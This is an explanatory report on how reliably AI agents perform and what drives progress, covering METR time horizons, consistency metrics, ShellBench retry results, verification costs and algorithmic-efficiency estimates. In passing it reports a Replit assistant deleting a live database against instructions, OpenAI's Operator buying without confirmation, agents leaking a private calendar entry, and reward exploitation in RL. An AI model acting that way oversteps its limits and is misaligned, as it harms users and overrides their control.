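The chance of success is 50% when λt = −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and 80% when λt = −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.223/0.693 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever λ is.

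METR's pairs don't fit this prediction. The figures below for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from the older task collection. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon expected at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 28 min | 20 min | 0.23 |
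| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

The intervals are wide enough that GPT-5's pair alone can't rule out a constant rate. Claude Opus 4.6's pair is harder to reconcile with one. Even if its 50% horizon were only 5 hours, the bottom of the interval Lee gives, a constant rate would put the 80% horizon at 97 minutes. All four ratios also differ from the constant-rate prediction in the same direction.

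The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 97 minutes. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.21, close to o3's, whereas either half alone would give 0.32.

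METR saw this kind of unevenness in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A falling ratio means that agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant failure rate would predict. For a task twice as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts 25% success and METR's curve gives 36%. For 99% success, a constant rate allows tasks of about 2 minutes, while the curve allows only about 30 seconds. Nobody has tested the 30-second figure. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is weak evidence about reliability, and no measurement yet shows whether agents face the "march of nines" that Karpathy described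 for cars.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with instructions a newcomer can follow and a result a program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate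 harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on such work at only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. These numbers, too, fit a mixture of easy and hard tasks better than a constant failure rate. A constant rate that gave 46% success at three hours would give 80% success at about 52 minutes.

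Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Part of the gap arises because METR times testers who are new to each task. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. He puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 4 hours, which might be as little as 24 minutes of an insider's work. On that estimate, the benchmark and company figures are fairly close, although OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October.

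### Measuring consistency apart from ability

A time horizon mixes two questions, whether an agent can do a task and whether it does so every time. Rabanser and colleagues used twelve metrics for the four parts of reliability that they separate from ability:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and resource use across repeated runs |
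| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, after changes in data formats, and after rewording |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate, ability of confidence to separate successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without rule violations, and severity of the violations |

They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, and repeated each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, using files and reasoning in several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

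Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models judged their own chances of success more accurately on average and broke fewer rules. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, yet many did worse when a request was reworded. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

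Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. Suppose two agents each try three tasks, with five runs per task. One succeeds 5, 4 and 0 times, so its task scores are 1, 0.36 and 1, and its consistency is 0.79. The other succeeds 3 times on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent.

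Because the formula gives constant failure the same score as constant success, it can hide real progress. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task keeps the same score, 0.64. One that goes from never succeeding to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from how the score is defined. With only five runs, the score also tends to be too high. A task on which the agent succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

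Another weakness of the overall score is that outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. A further ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar actions each time, which many users wouldn't care about if the result were right. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some of their metrics don't suit every purpose. A brainstorming tool, for instance, should not produce the same ideas on every run.

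They also answer the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The more serious limitation is that their newest model dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They also used only one harness per test, and neither harness was a leading commercial product. Their results are good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different speeds, but don't show how consistent the best agents are now.

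### ShellBench: failures that repeat

Koc and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. They based their tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, such as to choose a restaurant or reply to a clinic. Each task came with a realistic collection of files, typically 188, some of which were out of date or contradictory. The agents attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 attempts. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion for correctness and safety.

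GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with 62.5% of attempts passing. If its attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one pass in three would have been 1 − 0.375³, and the chance of three passes 0.625³. The measured results were quite different:

| GPT-6 Astra, three attempts at a task | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passes | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |

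The model passed about half the tasks on all three attempts and failed about a quarter on all three. Only 26% had mixed results, so failures cluster on particular tasks, as they did for GPT-5 in METR's tests.

This makes retrying much less useful than a user would expect from the average. The first attempt fails but at least one of the next two passes in 75.1 − 62.5 = 12.6% of cases. Since 37.5% of first attempts fail, two retries succeed after only about a third of failures, whereas independent attempts would succeed after 86%. After a failure, it is often better to supply missing information or do the task by hand. After a success, the next two attempts both pass 78% of the time (48.8/62.5), twice as often as they would if attempts were independent.

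Some of the repeated failures come from strict grading. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files it relied on. Of 531 attempts by all the models, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Without the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's average would have been 74.7%. Naming sources is still useful, though, because it lets a user check the answer quickly.

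Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it also made mistakes. In a sample of its decisions on single criteria, people agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. When the team had it grade 40 unchanged results repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Such errors make agents look somewhat less able and less consistent than they are. The first-place ranking of OpenClaw's harness means little, because it led by a hundredth of a point and the lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

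The safety results are harder to excuse. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to the clinic. In a freight-bill task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Other safety criteria partly measured completeness, since an answer could fail them by leaving something out.

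### When checking is cheap

An agent that fails a third of the time can still save work if somebody can check its results quickly. Suppose a task takes a person time T, checking the agent's result takes time C, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected time is C + (1 − p)T, which is less than T when C is less than pT. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, delegation saves time if checking takes less than about 62% as long as doing the task. Work at an agent's 50% horizon can also be worth delegating if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work and catches the errors.

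Automatic checks can make even a low success rate useful, because the agent can keep trying until a result passes. How far a user can trust that result depends on how often the check accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and a check accepts all of its correct answers, an accepted answer has a 92% chance of being correct when the check also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a 53% chance when it accepts 10%. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but they don't raise the chance that an accepted answer is correct, so a program that passes a limited set of tests may still be wrong.

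The strictest checks are proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody could have reviewed such a revision by eye, but the checker would have rejected the new version if any step had failed, so Claude's errors along the way did not make the result less reliable.

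Engineers can apply the same method to software by stating a property, such as "this program never reads outside its memory", as a theorem about the code. An agent can then write the program and a proof of the theorem, and the checker confirms that the property holds for every input the theorem covers. People still have to make sure the theorem captures the property they intended, because a program can satisfy a badly chosen property and be useless.

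Errors are also fairly easy to catch in code with thorough tests, in calculations that a second program can repeat, and in answers that cite a short passage in a file. They are harder to catch in a research plan, whose faults may take months to appear, or in a summary of hundreds of documents that the user hasn't read. But easy checking doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's engineers can run the serving code that its agents write, yet the agents succeeded at only a quarter of those tasks.

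Some agent actions do damage before any check can catch them. Rabanser and colleagues note that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such mistakes are easy to recognize afterwards, but preventing them requires a harness that gives the agent a copy to work on, or holds back deletions and payments until a person approves them.

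## Comparing the cases: what scale, data, tooling and algorithms each contributed

Software agents improved through better training, better harnesses and checks that are easy to run, and nobody has fully separated the effects of the three. Experiments identify the causes much more clearly in some of the other cases.

| Case | What made the prototype unreliable | What removed or contained the fault | Strongest evidence for that cause | What still fails |
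|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Extra layers stalled training or made results worse | Better starting parameters, batch normalisation, residual connections | Residual connections alone cut a 34-layer network's error from 28.5% to 25.0% | Accuracy drops on pictures from a new source |
| Research software | Researchers wrote gradients and training code by hand | Shared frameworks that calculate gradients | Weak: Raff reproduced papers needing a graphics chip more often than expected | Silent bugs, data leakage, incomplete code |
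| Image generators | Two competing networks circled or collapsed | Diffusion's fixed target; later, better GAN losses | Indirect: a new loss and penalties also steadied a small GAN | Some choices of target and loss make diffusion unstable |
| Pre-training | Loss spikes and broken chips interrupted runs | Limits on attention scores, better optimisers, automatic recovery | Kimi K2 had no spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens; PaLM had about 20 in 0.78 trillion | Some runs spike again after repeated restarts |
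| Reinforcement learning | The random seed could decide the result | Pre-trained starting models, careful implementation | Fitted ceilings of three ScaleRL runs differed by at most 0.015 | Sudden breakdowns, exploitation of poor rewards |
| Chat assistants | Small changes to a prompt changed the answer | Training on human demonstrations and comparisons | Labellers preferred a model trained this way to a GPT-3 over 100 times larger | Invented facts, misread pictures |
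| Self-driving cars | Roads presented situations that no demonstration had covered | Learned perception, maps, simulators, remote staff | None that separates the causes | School buses, flooded roads, closed ramps |
| Software agents | Models could not test or correct their own work | Training on checkable tasks, harnesses that run tests | A new harness raised GPT-5.4 from 51% to 95% on CORE-Bench | The same task succeeds once and fails the next time |

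The evidence about causes is best for faults in training, because a laboratory can train the same network twice and change only one thing. Finished systems are harder to compare this way. Nobody can run a taxi service for ten years with detailed maps and then repeat those years without them, so the record mostly shows that reliability improved without showing what caused the improvement.

### Faults that a new method removed

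Some faults persisted despite more data and computing power, and went away only when researchers changed the method. For example, training the plain 34-layer network for three times as long did not help, but adding shortcut connections with no extra parameters did.

If a method fixed a fault, removing the method should bring the fault back, even on modern equipment. For example, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tried a few times to train ShuffleNet, a compact image classifier, without batch normalisation. They could not get it to learn. They suspected that carefully chosen starting parameters would have solved the problem, as De and Smith found for residual networks.

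*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) rebuilt a published language-model training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. Its version of GPT-3's recipe still produced gradient spikes on one collection of text, even on newer hardware and with a tiny fraction of GPT-3's computation.

Fixes such as residual blocks or a corrected optimiser are easy to copy. Once a framework includes them, people can avoid the original faults without ever having heard of them. This is probably one of tooling's largest contributions to training reliability, though it is hard to measure.

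### Faults that faded with data or scale

Training on more varied pictures halved the drop in accuracy that classifiers suffered on a new test set. A larger GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews but no steadier on news topics. BigGAN no longer collapsed within the usual training time when its developers gave it over 200 times as many pictures. More data or scale reduced these faults by different amounts on different tasks, and nobody could say in advance how much data or scale would be enough.

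Reinforcement learning gained the most from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) says new algorithms helped but calls its recent success substantially a data breakthrough, because pre-training had produced models that could already earn some reward.

Scale also caused faults, such as BigGAN's training collapses and more frequent chip failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on larger models were generally safer and more robust, but often no more consistent. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more between runs. Agents became consistent more slowly than they became capable, so scale alone did not produce reliability.

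### Faults that tooling contains

Broken chips still interrupt large training runs, but software now handles most of the recovery. Similarly, tests help agents recover from errors, and remote staff do the same for self-driving cars. The faults still occur in all three cases, and somebody pays for the spare chips, the repeated work or the staff.

People provide the same protection when they review an assistant's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this review allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite errors that would be unacceptable without supervision.

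Some of this work does not show up in measures of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses its chips at 60% of their top speed. When it buys more chips, new bottlenecks between them reduce this to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. An outsider would see only that the company had more computing power, but without the engineers it would have got a third less computing from its chips.

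### Measuring progress by saved computation

Several studies have tried to quantify the drivers of progress. Most use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations and the new method reaches it with C / f(C), the gain is f(C). For instance, if a new method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss for which the old one needed 10²¹, the gain is 10. The gain is written as a function of C because it can vary with the amount of computation, and this matters a great deal.

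Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to image classifiers. They trained an AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public PyTorch code, and recorded when each one matched AlexNet's top-five accuracy of 79.1%. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training pictures at 0.77 billion operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The gain is therefore

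(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44.

This means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have gained a factor of about 11.

Seemingly minor training choices affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the newer networks, which often made them look two to four times more efficient without noticeably changing their final accuracy.

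They credited the 44-fold gain to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between units, automatic searches for better designs, and networks of a more suitable size. They acknowledged that they had not tested each of these separately, and cited Lipton and Steinhardt's paper on why such tests matter. They did test size, and found that shrinking a 50-layer residual network to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy made it 2.1 times more efficient, so part of the gain came from choosing the right size.

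In a public contest, the cost of training a classifier to the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network fell by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The largest algorithmic gain that Hernandez and Brown measured for that accuracy was a factor of about 10. The rest came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and software that used the chips more fully. The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable share for tooling.

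### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Nobody has retrained all the important language models of the past decade, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected published and new results for 231 models on three standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each year makes parameters and training text more effective:

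L = A / (N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the year of publication. If a is positive, a model published later behaves as if it had more parameters than it does, and if b is positive, it behaves as if it had been trained on more tokens than it was.

The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. (Later papers usually cite this figure for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data.) Over the same period, the computation used for training grew about a million-fold. By a more careful estimate, 60–95% of the improvement came from scale and 5–40% from algorithms.

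The 22,000 figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years would mean a gain of anywhere from about 17 million down to 190. None of the 231 models directly showed a gain of even 10,000. The method also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better text, because both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

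### Do separate gains multiply?

The researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, looked for the 22,000 by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These are the gains from the modern versions:

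| Change | Gain when tested separately |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9. For the changes made to the transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55 and the result only 1.33. (When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the measured gains were 5.9 and 2.7, still below the predictions.)

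Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an analogy. If you put a Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than the Model T did, because its other parts were designed for a different engine. You would then overestimate how much of a century of progress in cars came from engines. Similarly, when putting one old part into a modern network makes it much worse, some of the damage comes from the mismatch.

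For this reason, an ablation in any of the eight cases shows that a part matters in a particular design, but not how much of the total progress came from it. Khatri and colleagues found the same thing in reinforcement learning, where more precise arithmetic considerably raised the performance ceiling of an older recipe but hardly mattered in the finished one.

### A gain that grows with scale

A gain of 7.9 leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. To find the rest, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each family. After they subtracted 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, the remaining loss was

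86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

The exponents matter most because they determine how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. When a transformer's computation increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match its loss, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer at the highest loss compared and 29 times as much at a lower one, and it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017. The transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so the later improvements gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

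Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text also saves more at large scales. Extending both trends to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives this breakdown:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
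| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The first two factors multiply to about 1,309, so their combined share is ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 7.18 / 8.12, or 88%.

The total of 3,360 depends heavily on the extrapolation. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point within the measured range. Another version of the abstract gives a total of 6,930. The two main changes account for most of the gain in all these calculations. A more basic worry is that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The team found earlier work in which better settings narrowed the gap between Adam and plain gradient descent, which people had long thought much worse for transformers.

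*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar result from independent tests on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5, whereas published estimates for the transformer at large scale range from 10 to 50. The tests used only one model size, so the evidence that gains grow with scale comes from the literature, not from the experiment.

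If the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic improvement depends on the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers grows about 63% a year as developers use more computation. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models stay about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

### How much of the progress is data?

Millidge objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because it usually means any progress that more computation doesn't explain, and much of that comes from better data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data themselves, but judged from other studies that most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

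Patel and Han tested this directly by combining training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with text collections from the same years, from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had recommended) to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages. Because the loss depends on the text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, the better text gave a gain of 12.0 and the better recipes 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the text accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

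The two gains don't multiply either. Improving both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give about 44-fold. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests don't cover such material. Patel and Han add that careful data selection probably helps small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

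*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from a single example. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5, and data 8. Data therefore accounts for a third of the reduction on a log scale, or 45% if hardware is left out. Byrnes guessed the factors to fit the total, and he says he is not an expert on the subject.

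He also estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, better learning algorithms have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Tuning software to hardware can save a lot when the first version is crude, but the savings are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts much of this criticism. He acknowledges that his paper may have greatly overestimated the rate because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software. He now thinks that better data and a few scale-dependent changes explain most of the measured gains. He still puts the overall rate at around 10-fold a year, partly because his newer work gave higher figures. That work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), puts the results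 of 179 models on 38 tests onto one scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 |
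| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, including data quality | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, the essay's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Those near the bottom include more kinds of improvement and depend more on records of published models, whose training computation outsiders often have to guess. The experiments give lower rates but leave out methods that help only large models.

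### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) makes an older and broader argument that scale deserves the main credit. *The Bitter Lesson* claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have outperformed others by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as though their computing power were fixed, so they look for improvements elsewhere. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen describes Sutton's warning against the temptation to build experts' knowledge into a system instead of relying on search and learning.

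AlexNet fits this account well, since an old general method won once it had fast chips and enough images. CLIP fits too, because it learned from existing captions instead of a list of categories drawn up by experts. The transformer's steeper curve illustrates the lesson almost directly, because the architecture's main advantage is making better use of additional computation.

But Sutton's lesson doesn't say that computation is enough. Hernandez and Brown point out that scaling up DQN, an early program that learned Atari games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken a thousand times more computation. They conclude that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and neither is negligible. Sutton could reply that AlphaGo's search and learning are the kind of general methods his essay recommends.

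Self-driving is a harder case for Sutton's view. Waymo, with its detailed maps and expert rules, opened a driverless service years before Tesla, which relied more on learning. General methods may still prove better eventually, since Sutton's essay is about periods longer than a typical research project. But a company that needs an acceptable crash rate now can use expert knowledge to get the reliability that learning has not yet achieved.

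### Saved computation is not reliability

All these studies measure either efficiency or ability, not how often training runs fail or finished systems make mistakes. A method can improve reliability without saving much computation.

Suppose two training recipes both need 10²⁰ operations for a successful run, but one succeeds in one run out of five and the other in 19 out of 20. The compute-equivalent gain of one over the other is 1, because the comparison uses only successful runs. But if failed runs continue to the end, the first recipe takes an average of 5 × 10²⁰ operations per success and the second about 1.05 × 10²⁰. The difference matters even more for a very large run, because the developer may be able to afford only one attempt.

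The researchers recognise this gap. Hernandez and Brown note that some improvements greatly widen the range of hyperparameters that work, but their measure excludes this benefit because it counts only the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules save little computation but make training noticeably more stable. In their own small test, plain gradient descent needed only 1.67 times as much computation as AdamW, but they found scaling up a transformer with plain gradient descent nearly impossible when the batches were large.

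Patel and Han go further, arguing that better models were valuable mainly because they made large amounts of computation usable at all, rather than because they saved it. Without them, gradients explode or memory runs out as networks and clusters grow. If this is right, the usual division between scale and algorithms gives scale too much credit, because some of the computation would have been useless without the algorithms. The cases support this. Plain networks got worse when researchers added layers, and several reinforcement learning recipes broke down long before the computing budget ran out.

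The efficiency studies provide even less evidence about reliability in use. Most cover pre-training, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The same report lists simple tasks on which leading systems still struggled in early 2026, including counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long jobs. A lower average loss on ordinary text wouldn't show whether a model had overcome either weakness.

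Deliberate training may improve reliability in use. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that it explains why realistic confidence and obedience to rules clearly improved. By contrast, some of the newest models became worse at identifying their own wrong answers on GAIA. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that deliberate training can also raise consistency, which has hardly improved.

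## What the history implies for forecasts

People who forecast AI usually assume that a measurable pattern will continue, such as the growth of computing power, the rise of test scores, or the number of years inventions take to become products. Each assumption has held in some of the eight cases and failed in others. When past forecasts were wrong, they mostly erred in the same direction.

### How past forecasts turned out

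Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world politics) were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

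| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
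| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, and certainly by November, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low, partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast a low score can rise. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every four months. If its score starts at 2%, it reaches 14% after a year, a gain of 12 points. Someone who adds another 12 points would forecast 26% for the following year, but the model would reach 57%.

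One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%; the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a hacking test.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had run a similar exercise earlier. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests as of June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast for a video-understanding test was close. Only accuracy on images deliberately altered to fool a classifier fell short of the forecast, at 66.6% against 70.4%. This was the only one of the four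 tests that measured how well models handle disturbed inputs, though a single test is weak evidence that reliability lags behind ability.

Some forecasts were about right or too high. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an earlier survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their predictions about right overall. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Revenue was an exception, since Anthropic was earning much more in September 2026 than the scenario had projected for its leading company.

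Forecasters are also overconfident. Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right.

### Why dates for services came too early

Forecasts of driverless cars, such as Ford's and Elon Musk's in 2016, erred in the other direction. In the same year Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ them. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who only read scans. He was less wrong about the technology, since US regulators have approved about a hundred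 AI systems for interpreting scans.

The record only partly supports the conclusion that people underestimate what systems will be able to do but expect dependable services too soon. The optimistic dates come mostly from 2016 and from people with a product to sell, whereas most of the pessimistic scores come from 2021 or later and from people without one. Revenue is an even clearer exception, because superforecasters set their revenue figure too low even though customers pay for services, not test scores.

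The two groups of services differ more clearly in how serious a mistake is. Chat assistants and programming agents could earn money before they were reliable, but robotaxis could not.

### Extending the growth of inputs

One way to forecast is to estimate how fast developers' inputs will grow and use a scaling law to predict results from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The method assumes that this growth will continue and that the scaling law will still hold at sizes nobody has tried.

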